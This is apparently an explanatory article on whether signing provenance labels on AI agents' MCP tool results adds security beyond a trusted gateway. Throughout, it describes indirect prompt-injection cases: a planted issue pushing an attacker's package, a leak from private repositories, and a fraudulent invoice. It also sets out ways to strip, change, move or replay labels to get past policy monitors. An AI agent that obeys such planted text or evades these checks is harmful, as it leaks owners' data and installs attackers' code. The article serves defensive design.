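# Signed provenance labels on AI agents' tool results: when a signature adds security beyond a trusted gateway

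## Tool results, gateways, integrity labels and signatures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, usually by calling tools. Tools are functions that search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or edit a file. The agent acts on the data they return, some of which comes from people its owner trusts and some from strangers. A provenance label is short metadata, attached to a tool's result, that records whether the data came from a trusted source. A gateway between the agent and its tools often attaches the label. Some designs also add a digital signature, so that later recipients can check who issued the label and whether anyone has altered it. Signing adds overhead, and it improves security only where someone could otherwise tamper with a label that someone else relies on.

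### How a tool result reaches the model

Agents commonly call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the protocol's current version in July.

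The Model Context Protocol specification's overview, *Architecture* (2026), splits the work among a host, clients and servers. The agent host is the program that runs the agent's model, holds its context (the text the model reads before producing its next output) and enforces security policy. A server offers tools and may run on the same machine or across the internet. The host creates one client for each server, solely to exchange messages with it. Servers should never receive the whole conversation, which stays with the host.

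The client first discovers the available tools by sending a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema. The host passes these descriptions to the model. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a `get_weather` call for New York returns a text block with the temperature and cloud cover. A result can also include a `_meta` field for additional metadata, which can hold a label.

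*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the next part of the cycle. The host keeps a list of messages, each marked with the role of its source (system, user, assistant or tool). It appends the tool result to this list, turns the whole list into a single string and feeds it to the model, which either requests another call or gives its final answer. The host can refuse a requested call because the host, not the model, executes it.

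GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* defines a gateway as a transparent proxy between the client and the servers. The client connects to one address, and the gateway forwards each call to the right server. Results return through the gateway, so it can label, filter or block them before they reach the host. The current version of MCP puts the method and tool name in the headers of each web request, which lets a gateway route and authorise calls without opening the message body. Labelling takes more work because, to determine whether a comment came from a maintainer or a stranger, the gateway has to examine the result and interpret it using knowledge of the service that produced it.

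Whether the label needs protection after that depends on where the trust boundary is, meaning the line around components that one operator controls and that already rely on one another for security. The gateway and the agent host are normally inside the same boundary if one company runs both, while a partner company's agent is outside it. The NSA would divide the system further, with agents, plugins, models and users each in a separate zone.

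### Prompt injection

The single string makes agents easy to attack. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so text that arrives as data can steer it just as the user's request can. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will later read, and the model may obey them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares such a model to an "inherently confusable deputy". An outsider can trick it into using its owner's permissions for the outsider's benefit. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the centre's warning that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

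Recent evidence supports the warning. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI built an automated attack system, GPT-Red, that consistently got past the defences of its own GPT-5.5 model. Levi showed in *GitLost* that an outsider could make GitHub's agent leak data from an organisation's private code repositories by posting a crafted issue (a bug report or request) in a public one. Planted text can do harm without containing an instruction. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an invoice that carries an attacker's bank account number. An agent that follows the user's plan exactly still pays the attacker.

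### Labels and information-flow control

Since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, information-flow control puts the safeguard in ordinary software around the model. It uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records how much the operator trusts the data's source to influence the agent's actions; in the simplest scheme, it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, either as a level such as "public" or as a list of permitted readers.

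Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks the method into three steps:

1. Label. Every piece of data that enters the agent gets an integrity label and a confidentiality label.
2. Propagate. Whatever the agent derives from that data inherits labels from it.
3. Check before acting. Before each tool call, a policy engine reads the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The second step needs a rule for mixtures. Girrens and Wang write a label as a pair (c, i), with c for confidentiality and i for integrity, and combine the labels of two sources like this:

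(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

The symbol ⊔ gives the least restrictive confidentiality level that is at least as strict as both sources' levels, and ⊓ gives the highest integrity level that exceeds neither source's. An agent that reads a stranger's public bug report and a trusted, staff-only design note therefore produces text that is both untrusted and staff-only.

When the confidentiality label is a list of readers, combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's example is an agent that handles email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed Alex to ask about sales. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would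 have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

Passing data through a model does not improve its label. Nobody can reliably tell which words in the context shaped the output, so in the standard approach of Costa and colleagues the output takes the combined label of everything the model read. A summary of an untrusted email carries the same risk as the email, so Girrens and Wang label it untrusted too. Otherwise an attacker could get a planted instruction treated as trusted by having a model paraphrase it.

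The third step provides the protection. Costa and colleagues tested their system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with built-in injection attacks. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, but every agent design they tried, including FIDES, let practical attacks through without the policy checks. Strict checking also makes agents less able to complete ordinary tasks. In Girrens and Wang's system, it cut attack success on the same benchmark to zero, but the score for ordinary tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected legitimate plans that fed outside data into sensitive tools.

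These guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot manipulate the labels. That is a reasonable assumption inside one program's memory, but it is less obvious in a message, because a label in `_meta` is plain text that any software handling the message can rewrite. The same goes for the server identity that MCP servers attach to their results. The reference for the official Python kit, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes this identity as self-reported and unverified, and rules it out for any security purpose.

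### What TLS, a MAC and a signature each protect

By default, MCP relies on the network connection to protect messages. The NSA notes that the protocol cannot enforce encryption or check whether a message is intact. Three standard tools can provide this protection, and they differ mostly in how far it extends.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts one connection, detects any alteration in transit, and lets the client verify the server's identity. These protections end where the connection ends. A gateway decrypts the server's result, handles it unencrypted, and sends it to the host over a second connection, so TLS on both connections stops an eavesdropper on the network but not a compromised gateway. Nothing from TLS stays attached to the data, so a host that stores a result cannot use it to prove to a third party what the server sent.

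A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. Unlike TLS protection, the check value travels with the message, so it survives storage and any number of intermediaries, and an intermediary without the key cannot alter the message undetected. Because the key is shared, anyone who can verify a MAC can also forge one. If two companies share a key, each can recognise the other's messages, but neither can prove to an outsider which of them wrote a given message.

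A digital signature removes that limit by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which lets anyone check signatures but not make them. A recipient who has never met the signer can therefore rely on a signature, even years later, if the recipient has the right public key and the private key has stayed secret. A signature does not hide the data or make it true. It covers only the exact bytes signed, so the signer and verifier must also agree on how to write the data out as bytes. If an agent summarises a signed document, the summary needs a new signature.

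The NSA recommends signing sensitive MCP messages, giving them expiry times and protecting against repeated messages. It makes no exception for traffic that stays within one operator's systems, where the value of a signature is hardest to see.

### The running example: an issue, a summary and a second agent

For example, an outsider might open an issue in an open-source project's public code repository. The outsider writes that the program crashes on large files and that the problem is fixed by installing a certain helper package, which the outsider controls.

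The project runs a triage agent, which sorts incoming issues. This is an ordinary setup; a sample workflow in GitHub's *Using MCPs* starts an agent on each newly opened issue. When the triage agent fetches the issue, the project's gateway labels the result untrusted and public because the author has no standing in the project. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how GitHub's system already grades content similarly, by its author's relationship to the repository.

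The triage agent writes a two-line summary saying that large files cause a crash and that the helper package fixes it. The summary reads like ordinary technical advice, but it is still untrusted under the propagation rule. The project sends it to a contractor, a separate organisation whose own host runs a coding agent with permission to change the code. The contractor's policy requires a person to approve any code change that rests on untrusted input. Some months later, an auditor uses stored records to trace the run's provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what each agent did with it. Such records seldom come with proof that they are intact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering.

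The project's gateway and triage agent are inside the same trust boundary. The summary crosses that boundary when it goes to the contractor, and the records cross it when they go to the auditor. TLS protects the summary in transit, but the contractor cannot use it to check whether the label was still correct when the project sent it.

The outsider wrote the issue's text and has no access to its label. Tampering with the label takes a position further along, somewhere between the gateway and the contractor's policy check, or in the stored records. Someone in that position has four moves:

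1. Strip the label. The tamperer deletes the field that marks the summary as untrusted. If the contractor's host treats unlabelled input as trusted, the coding agent can install the package without anyone's approval. If the host treats a missing label as untrusted, the move achieves nothing.
2. Change the label. The tamperer replaces "untrusted" with "trusted". A cautious default for missing labels is no help here.
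3. Attach the label to other content. The tamperer copies a genuine "trusted" label from a maintainer's comment onto the summary of the outsider's issue. Even a signed label would pass the check if the signature covered only the label, so the signer has to bind label and content together.
4. Replay an old result. Suppose a maintainer once asked the contractor, in a properly labelled message, to use version 2 of some library. A year later, after researchers have found a security hole in version 2, the tamperer sends the same message again. The label and the content are both genuine and any signature on them still verifies. To catch the replay, the contractor's host needs something that marks the message as used or out of date, such as a nonce (a value that the sender uses only once) or an expiry time.

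## The case for relying on the gateway alone inside one trust boundary

When one company runs both the gateway and the agent host, signing the provenance labels on tool results may add nothing. The authenticated connection between the two already shows that a label came from the gateway. The host also has to rely on the gateway's grading of the source with or without a signature, since a signature doesn't show that the grade is correct.

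The argument can be tested against each place where an attacker could be:

- On the connection between the gateway and the host. An authenticated channel such as TLS already exposes any change to the label or the data, and it rejects recorded traffic that someone plays back.
- Inside the gateway. The attacker can mark a stranger's issue "trusted" and sign it with the gateway's own key.
- Inside the agent host. The attacker can skip the signature check, or run it and ignore the label.
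- At the source, as the author of a malicious issue or the operator of a dishonest tool. The bad data arrives before the gateway labels it, so the gateway signs it like anything else.

The channel already protects against an attacker on the connection, and a gateway's signature does not stop other attackers. Signing also gives the operator one more key to store, protect and replace.

The case is stronger still if the gateway both assigns the label and enforces the policy. The label then never has to leave the gateway, so nobody further along can tamper with it.

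### Enforcement inside the gateway

GitHub Agentic Workflows works this way. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, to sort issues, update documentation and investigate failed tests. GitHub released it as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over any ordinary container (an isolated environment for running a program), including the agent's, and run arbitrary code there. The agent's container can reach the network only through a firewall with a list of allowed domains. The gateway runs in a separate container and launches the tool servers. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, only the gateway can access the credentials for those servers, so a hijacked agent can't use them to fetch an issue directly.

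When the agent asks for a list of open issues, four things happen:

1. The gateway forwards the call to GitHub's tool server and receives the response.
2. A guard, a module written for one particular data source, labels each item. If the response lacks something the guard needs, such as an issue's author, the guard can make a read-only call to look it up.
3. A reference monitor, the component that enforces the rules, compares each item's labels with the agent's and removes the items that fail.
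4. The gateway returns what is left.

Guards run in a sandbox inside the gateway and make no access decisions, according to the gateway's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the public index of Go packages. The monitor has no GitHub-specific logic and compares sets of tags without interpreting them. GitHub Next explains that adding a source such as Jira therefore requires a new guard but no change to the monitor.

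The monitor applies one rule to reads and another to writes. Let C and I be the sets of confidentiality and integrity tags, with a subscript *a* for the agent and *r* for the resource that it wants to use:

Read allowed if Cᵣ ⊆ Cₐ and Iᵣ ⊇ Iₐ

Write allowed if Cₐ ⊆ Cᵣ and Iᵣ ⊆ Iₐ

An agent can read an item only if the agent has clearance for every private source the item came from and the item carries every integrity tag the agent requires. It can write to a destination only if the agent has every integrity tag the destination requires and the destination has clearance for every private source on the agent's label. For example, an agent restricted to approved content from one repository might require the tag `approved:myorg/web-app`. The monitor would then remove a stranger's comment, which lacks the tag that a collaborator's comment has.

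In practice, most of the protection these rules provide comes from the integrity half of the read rule. GitHub Next says the system tracks confidentiality but does not yet use it to stop leaks. The guard for the agent's output channel sets no integrity requirement, so that half of the write rule always passes there. GitHub protects writes by other means. The agent has read-only permissions, and its proposed changes wait in a buffer until it finishes. Separate software then limits the kind and number of changes and removes secrets, and a second AI agent looks for malicious content. A job with write permission applies the changes only after these steps.

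### How the gateway grades an item

The guard derives each item's base level from GitHub's own records: the author's association with the repository, whether a maintainer has merged the content, and whether the repository is private. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests (proposed code changes) and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
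| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
| unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Content from people with no history in the project |
| blocked | Content from users on the project's block list |

Maintainers can adjust the base level. They can list trusted or blocked users, and they can put GitHub's ordinary issue labels, such as `human-reviewed`, on single items. GitHub applies the first of these rules that fits:

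- If the author is on the block list, the level is blocked.
- If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
- If the author is on the trusted list or the item has an approval label, the level is max(base, approved).
- Otherwise, the level is the base.

The gateway then compares the result with the workflow's minimum. A refusal label therefore hides even a maintainer's merged work from an agent whose minimum is "approved". An approval label can raise an item's level but never lower it. GitHub's gateway specification requires the gateway to remove anything below the minimum before returning the response.

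In the running example, the outsider has no history in the project, so the issue's level is "none". The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", so the gateway would drop the issue and the model would never read about the helper package. Nobody could strip or change the issue's label on the way to the host, because only the gateway would ever have it.

But a triage agent that can't see strangers' issues is not much use. GitHub suggests a minimum of "unapproved" for community triage, which would still hide this issue. A maintainer could review the issue and add an approval label, or the project could lower the minimum to "none", in which case GitHub advises against applying the agent's output without review. The gateway's code also supports a third approach, which its pkg.go.dev documentation calls propagate mode. The gateway lets the item through, and if the item lacks any of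 the integrity tags on the agent's label, it removes those tags from the label. The label still stays inside the gateway, which can then block later writes that require the removed tags.

These grades can be wrong, and signing them would not correct them. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will label the attacker's comments "approved".

SAMOS, a research system from Brown University, labels whole tools instead of single items (Ntousakis, 2026, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*). A developer or administrator rates the confidentiality of what each tool reads as "high" or "low", and does the same for what it writes. The gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the session, which starts low unless the user chooses otherwise, and updates it after each call.

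Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server, in which an issue in a public repository contains instructions for the agent to copy private information into a public file. Once the agent has read the issue, SAMOS treats the session as public and blocks the agent's next attempt to read a private repository. The thesis includes no other evaluation and reports no attack success rates, task scores or timings. The case study shows that the design can stop one attack, but not how often it would obstruct ordinary work. For example, the same rule would stop a developer's agent from opening private code after it reads a public bug report.

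SAMOS also assumes that the tools behave correctly and don't try to leak data or bypass the gateway. This assumption matters most when one tool reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis proposes either splitting such a tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of what it read, but in the second case a malicious tool could falsely report "low". GitHub's guards work out the label themselves, but they use information from the tool server, so they depend on that server too.

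### Labels that travel to the client

Microsoft and GitHub have built a prototype in which labels do leave the server and the client enforces the policy. The labels are unsigned. GitHub's MCP server writes them into the result's `_meta` field, and for servers that don't produce labels, an open-source gateway can add them. For the outsider's issue, the field would contain:

```
"com.github.ifc/labels": {
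  "$": { "integrity": "untrusted",
         "confidentiality": "public" }
}
```

In JSONPath, a standard syntax for pointing to part of a JSON document, `$` refers to the whole document. A longer path such as `$.arguments.content` refers to a single argument of a tool call, so one message can have different labels for different parts. A label applies to everything nested inside the part it is attached to. A container with no label gets one from its contents.

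GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for these labels. It keeps one label for the whole context and updates it whenever a tool result arrives. When the model requests another call, the program attaches the context label to the request and checks it against a policy before the tool runs.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel shows how specific such a check can be. The policy allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, the policy engine fetches the list of channel members and checks whether all of them are allowed to read the content. If they are, it allows the message. If not, it asks the user for approval and names the people who would gain access. A planted instruction therefore can't widen the audience unless the user approves.

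The server's labels are simpler than the levels in Agentic Workflows, and the two systems can rate the same content differently. The server labels files in public repositories "untrusted" because anyone may have written them through a pull request, according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev. It labels files in private repositories "trusted" because only collaborators can add changes there. Agentic Workflows, however, gives a merged commit in a public repository its highest level. Both choices are defensible, and a signature could not show which one suits a given task.

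A label in `_meta` has no effect until some program acts on it. According to the documentation for an earlier version of the same package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the package only defines the format, and a separate service handles enforcement. Clients that don't recognise the labels behave as before. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server.

Because the prototype moves enforcement to the client, it changes which components the operator has to trust:

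| If an attacker controls... | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Microsoft and GitHub prototype | Would the gateway's signature on a result help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tool server | False facts about the author lead to a wrong level | The server can send a wrong label, or a lax policy for its own tools | No, the gateway would sign the wrong label |
| the labelling code | Untrusted items pass the filter | Untrusted items arrive as "trusted" | No, for the same reason |
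| the connection to the client | The attacker can alter the content | The attacker can alter the content or the label | Yes, unless the channel is already authenticated |
| the client | It cannot recover items that the gateway removed | It can reset the context label or skip the policy check | No |

The main difference is in the last row. GitHub's filter still works if an attacker controls the agent's container, while the prototype depends on the client throughout. Signing the results would not remove that dependence, because the client computes the context label from all the results it has received, and a signature on a single result does not cover the combination.

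A signature adds security only against an attacker on the connection between the gateway and the host, and a MAC would protect against that attacker equally well. The gateway and the host can share a key because neither needs to prove anything to an outsider.

### Conditions for leaving out the signature

The argument depends on four conditions, which deployed systems don't always meet.

First, there must be no route around the gateway. GitHub enforces this for its own data by isolating the agent's network and keeping credentials away from the agent. GitHub also filters the requests that `gh`, its command-line tool, makes in setup steps before the agent starts. That filter applies the minimum level but not the lists of blocked users and refusal labels, and a workflow's author can turn it off.

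Some text reaches the agent without passing through the gateway. The agent can fetch web pages from allowed domains through the firewall, and a separate step cleans up the text of the issue that triggered a workflow and passes it to the agent. The gateway's guards label neither, so there is no label to sign. SAMOS's arrangement is weaker because it relies on users to list the gateway in their configuration file in place of the servers. A user who adds a server directly bypasses the gateway.

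A large organisation can send its tool calls through one gateway. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a system in front of more than 60 MCP servers and 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, employees and Casper, the company's internal agent, made about 1.6 million calls through it, and automated jobs make several million more each week.

Snap also found that an authenticated connection was not enough to identify the original requester, even inside one company. If service A calls service B, and B calls service C, then C can verify only that B called. Snap solved this with a token that names both the original requester and the agent making the call. The token travels with the request through the gateway to the service behind it. Snap calls it an attestation token, but it contains nothing about who wrote the returned data or whether anyone altered it.

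The same difficulty arises when a labelled result passes through several internal services before the policy check, because the host can authenticate only the last of them. The case against signing is therefore strongest when the gateway connects directly to the host or enforces the policy itself.

The second condition is that the channel authenticates the gateway to the host. GitHub's specification requires the client to present an API key, which identifies the client to the gateway but doesn't authenticate the gateway to the client. The specification recommends TLS but doesn't require it, and the addresses it gives clients begin with "http". In Agentic Workflows, an isolated network on a single machine protects the responses, because only components that GitHub already trusts sit between the gateway and the agent. An operator who moved the gateway to another machine would lose that protection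 and need TLS or a MAC.

The third condition is that a single operator runs both ends. That operator can decide what "approved" means, apply the definition in both places and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. In the running example, the contractor doesn't control the project's gateway and may have good reason to doubt its labels. Even one company can contain several operators. At Snap, an agent gets access to a destructive tool only if both the agent's team and the tool's owner approve.

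Finally, enforcement must happen outside the model. If the host only adds the word "untrusted" to the text the model reads, the model may ignore it, and planted text can include the word "trusted". A signature in the context would not help, since a language model can't reliably verify one. GitHub's gateway removes untrusted items before the model sees them. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can instead store untrusted content in a variable. The main model then works with only the variable's name, and a separate, quarantined model reads the text.

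## The case for signing every tool result

In a large system, a tool result may pass through a cache, a message queue and another internal service between the gateway and the agent host. An attacker who controls any of these can change the label. People who favour signing every result want the host to be able to detect that change.

The case for signing every tool result starts from zero trust, the security principle that a component should not be trusted just because it is on an internal network. In *Zero Trust for Autonomous Agents*, Kanagalingam (2026) advises engineers to design "as if the attacker is already in".

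Zero trust alone doesn't require signatures. Kanagalingam asks for every request to be authenticated and authorised, and a company can authenticate its services to each other by using TLS with certificates on both sides of every internal connection. The case for signing also depends on the fact that TLS protects the connection rather than the message, and that a component behind the gateway often can't repeat a check the gateway made.

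The running example shows both. Suppose the project caches tool results so that its triage agent doesn't have to fetch the same issue twice. The gateway labels the outsider's issue "untrusted" and stores it. An attacker who has taken over the cache changes the label to "trusted". The host later reads the issue over a valid TLS connection to the cache, and nothing looks wrong. The host can't redo the gateway's check because it lacks the credentials to look up the author on GitHub. If the gateway had signed the label and the text together, the host would detect the change.

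The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists missing integrity and verification controls as a separate threat from failures of session and transport security.

### What the NSA and OWASP recommend

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 supports much of this argument, but it doesn't tell anyone to sign every tool result. The NSA writes that the authenticity of a message "should never be assumed", especially when a system processes sensitive data or makes security-critical decisions. Its specific advice varies in strength:

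- Developers *can* extend MCP with signatures inside the JSON message itself, to protect sensitive messages.
- Signatures that are valid for a limited time *can* give a session extra assurance "when needed".
- Messages *should* include an expiry time and data that lets the receiver recognise a repeat.
- Messages *should* cryptographically bind requests to their time and context.

The NSA recommends signing but doesn't require it, although it says organisations "must" adopt security controls beyond those the protocol suggests. Its advice on binding mentions only requests, whereas a provenance label is attached to a result. The NSA also doesn't say which component should hold the signing key.

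The NSA is concerned about both accidental and deliberate replay. Distributed systems sometimes deliver a message late or twice, and an attacker who hijacks a session can reuse it. MCP leaves handling repeats to implementers. It doesn't ensure that carrying out a request twice has the same effect as doing so once, so a repeated payment request could pay an invoice twice.

The NSA warns against one agent assuming that another's output is valid. It says each step should treat the previous step's output as untrusted input, even if it comes from an already vetted component. A signature would identify the component that sent the output, but under this advice the recipient would still have to inspect the output.

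The NSA is also cautious about gateways. It describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises using them carefully with sensitive data. This caution is a reason not to rely on a gateway alone, or on its signature.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives more specific advice in its MCP Security Cheat Sheet, which added a section on message integrity and replay in March 2026. According to razashariff, in *The NSA just published an MCP security playbook*, the section covers signing messages with asymmetric keys (the private and public pair behind a digital signature), adding nonces and timestamps, and pinning tool definitions with hashes. Pinning means storing a short fingerprint of a tool's definition so that the host can detect later changes.

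OWASP's AI security verification standard, AISVS, goes beyond the cheat sheet's advice by making one of these practices a testable requirement. As razashariff quotes it, MCP servers must sign their tool responses with a unique nonce and a timestamp so that the calling agent can verify "origin, integrity, and freshness". The requirement applies only to systems that aim for level 3, the standard's highest level.

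Raza Sharif, who wrote the post, has a commercial interest. He founded a company that sells agent security products, and he wrote MCPS, a proposed protocol that signs each MCP message (Sharif, 2026, *MCPS*). He also calls the NSA's advice "operational requirements", which is stronger than the NSA's own wording.

The AISVS rule gives the signing key to the tool server instead of the gateway. In the running example, GitHub's tool server would sign the issue before the gateway labelled it. An attacker in the gateway could no longer alter the issue's text undetected, but could still attach any label, because the server's signature doesn't cover labels added later. Server signatures also conflict with gateways that edit results. If the gateway removes a password from the text, the signature no longer matches what the host receives.

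### Signing everything that enters the context

In August 2026, Sergio Alvarez proposed a stricter rule that nothing unsigned should enter an agent's context. A host that follows this rule rejects any result without a signature, so an attacker gains nothing by removing the signature and label.

Taken literally, the rule also applies to the outsider's issue. The outsider has no key that the project recognises, so a component of the project, or GitHub's tool server, has to sign the issue on arrival. That signature can show which component delivered the text and how it graded the author, but the agent still needs the "untrusted" label and a policy for handling text labelled that way.

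Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit puts a MAC on MCP messages instead of a digital signature. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April as open-source software, in seven packages that teams can install separately. Its message format is in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification. The sender wraps each message in an envelope with a nonce, a timestamp and, optionally, the sender's name. It then computes a check value over all of them:

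check value = HMAC-SHA256(key, payload ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp ‖ sender)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard MAC built from a hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. If the payload is a complete tool result, the MAC covers both the content and any label in `_meta`, so nobody without the key can move a label from one result to another.

The receiver first rejects any message older than five minutes (the default), then any whose nonce it has already seen, and finally any whose check value doesn't match. The year-old request to install version 2 of a library would fail the first check.

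The specification names replay as the attack this mechanism prevents. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a self-assessment, describes the mechanism as protecting "every tool call and response" and lists it as a defence against tampering through compromised software dependencies. To defend against a compromised tool server, Microsoft instead scans the server's responses for planted instructions, leaked credentials and suspicious links. This makes sense because a server that held the key could produce a valid check value for a malicious response.

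The specification's plan for handling responses lists scanning, policy enforcement and logging, but no signing step. An operator who wants a MAC on every result must therefore ensure that the sender adds one and that the receiver refuses messages without one.

The MAC's weak point is its shared key, which must be at least 32 bytes long. Any agent host that holds the key can write a message and name the gateway as the sender. The self-assessment's sample code reads the key from an environment variable, which other code in the same program can normally read. That includes a compromised dependency, the threat the MAC is supposed to address.

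The key's exposure depends on where the operator runs the signer. In a post about using the toolkit with its Agent Framework, Microsoft says the toolkit adds its controls "in the same process" as the agent. An attacker who can run code in that process may be able to read a key stored there. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent guide, notes that the project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. A container limits what a hijacked agent can reach outside it, but doesn't hide a key stored inside it from the agent.

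Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026) rates the toolkit as covering the NSA's advice on integrity and replay. The rating is based on a review of the toolkit's code and documentation, which didn't examine how anyone has deployed the toolkit or where they keep the key.

### A precedent from OAuth

The closest precedent for signing inside one organisation's systems protects requests rather than results. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group for OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account, is drafting a signed token that accompanies a request from one internal service to the next.

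*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) starts from the zero-trust premise that attackers can compromise an isolated internal network and the services running on it. The threats it mentions include malicious insiders, hijacked administrator accounts, software defects and supply-chain attacks. An attacker inside the network might call a service without a customer request, impersonate a user, change the details of a request or steal the tokens that grant access.

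In their example, a customer asks to buy 100 Microsoft shares:

1. The public-facing service receives the order and the customer's access token.
2. It sends the token and the order's details to a separate transaction token service.
3. The token service returns a signed token containing the customer's identity, the purpose of the request, the share's ticker symbol, the quantity and an expiry time. The token in the example lasts six minutes.
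4. Each internal service checks the token's signature, the domain it is valid in and its expiry time before acting. It passes the token on unchanged with any further call.

If an attacker controls a service in the middle of the chain and changes the order to 10,000 shares, the next service can detect that the quantity differs from the signed one. TLS between the services would not expose the change. The design is aimed at attackers like this, who are already inside the network and handle a request after the token service has signed its details.

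Transaction tokens are a close but incomplete analogy for provenance labels. Like Snap's attestation token, a transaction token travels with the request. In the shares example, the replies are unsigned, so a compromised service could still return a false result. The precedent supports signing facts that several internal services will rely on, but it does not show that every tool result needs a signature.

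The tokens don't stop replay by themselves either. A service can store each transaction's identifier and reject repeats, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several copies of the service run without shared memory. They rely mainly on short token lifetimes of minutes or less.

The design is still a draft, last revised on July 30, 2026. A related draft, the IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), describes how an AI agent can obtain such a token, whether it acts on its own or for someone else.

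### Keeping the key away from the attacker

The strongest objection to signing every result is that a key gives no protection once an attacker controls the component that holds it. The signature in the cache example works because the cache has no key, but a compromised gateway would have one.

An operator can keep the signing key away from the services that need signatures. In the transaction token design, internal services never hold the key. They request tokens from a token service, which authenticates each requester and can refuse the request or limit what the token contains. For example, it might issue the public-facing gateway a token that states a transaction's amount but refuse the same request from a service later in the call chain. A replacement token must not allow any action that the original did not.

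An operator could protect labels in the same way, and the benefit would depend on how much work the separate service did:

| Who holds the key | Who can no longer forge a label | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway and the host share a MAC key | Services between them that can't read the key | The gateway, the host and anyone else with the key |
| The gateway holds a private key | The same services, and anyone who has only the public key | The gateway |
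| A separate service signs whatever the gateway submits | The same, plus a thief who has copied the gateway's files but can't log in to the signing service | The gateway, for as long as the attacker controls it |
| A separate service works out the label and signs it | The gateway as well | The separate service, or whoever supplies its facts |

In the third arrangement, a separate signer holds the key, so an attacker with access to the gateway can still request signatures on false labels but can't copy the key. If the key were on the gateway, the attacker could copy it and keep signing until the operator replaced it, even after losing access to the gateway. With a separate signer, the forging stops once the operator removes the attacker and any stolen login details stop working.

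Only the fourth arrangement stops a compromised gateway from getting false labels signed. The shares example does this on a small scale. The token includes the customer's status, "VIP", which the token service works out instead of copying from the original request. A labelling service could likewise fetch the outsider's issue from GitHub, look up the author and sign its own grade together with the text. It would then do the job of the gateway's guard, and an attacker who took it over could label anything "trusted". Moving the job helps only if the labelling service is harder to attack than the gateway, for example because it doesn't launch tool servers or accept connections from agents.

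## The case for signing only results that leave the boundary

A middle position between relying on the gateway alone and signing every result is to leave labels unsigned inside one operator's systems and sign them when they go to someone else. The argument is that a signature adds security when the party acting on a label did not see it assigned and can't rely on every component that has carried it since.

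Both conditions have to hold. The project's agent host has no view of the gateway grading an issue, but it receives the grade over a direct, authenticated connection from a component it already relies on. The contractor's host may receive the project's summary through a service that neither company controls. In the earlier cache example, both conditions hold inside the project's own network. An operator that can't rely on its cache should therefore treat the cache as outside the trust boundary. The middle position then calls for a signature there too.

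The simpler alternative to signing is mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates to prove their identities. If the recipient can connect this way directly to the gateway that assigned the label, no intermediary can alter the label.

### A separate agent host

Suppose the triage agent sends its summary out through the project's gateway. Because the agent has read a stranger's issue, the gateway labels the summary "untrusted" before posting it to a hosted ticketing service, where the contractor's host collects it. Both connections use TLS, but an attacker who controls the ticketing service can change the label to "trusted" before the summary is collected. The coding agent could then install the outsider's helper package without anyone's approval.

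To prevent this, the project's gateway signs the label and the summary together. The contractor's host verifies the signature with the project's public key before it applies its policy. The attacker can no longer change the label or substitute one from a maintainer's comment. Deleting the label and signature fails too, provided the contractor's host treats unsigned messages as untrusted. An old message still passes unless the signed data lets the host detect that the message has already been used or is out of date.

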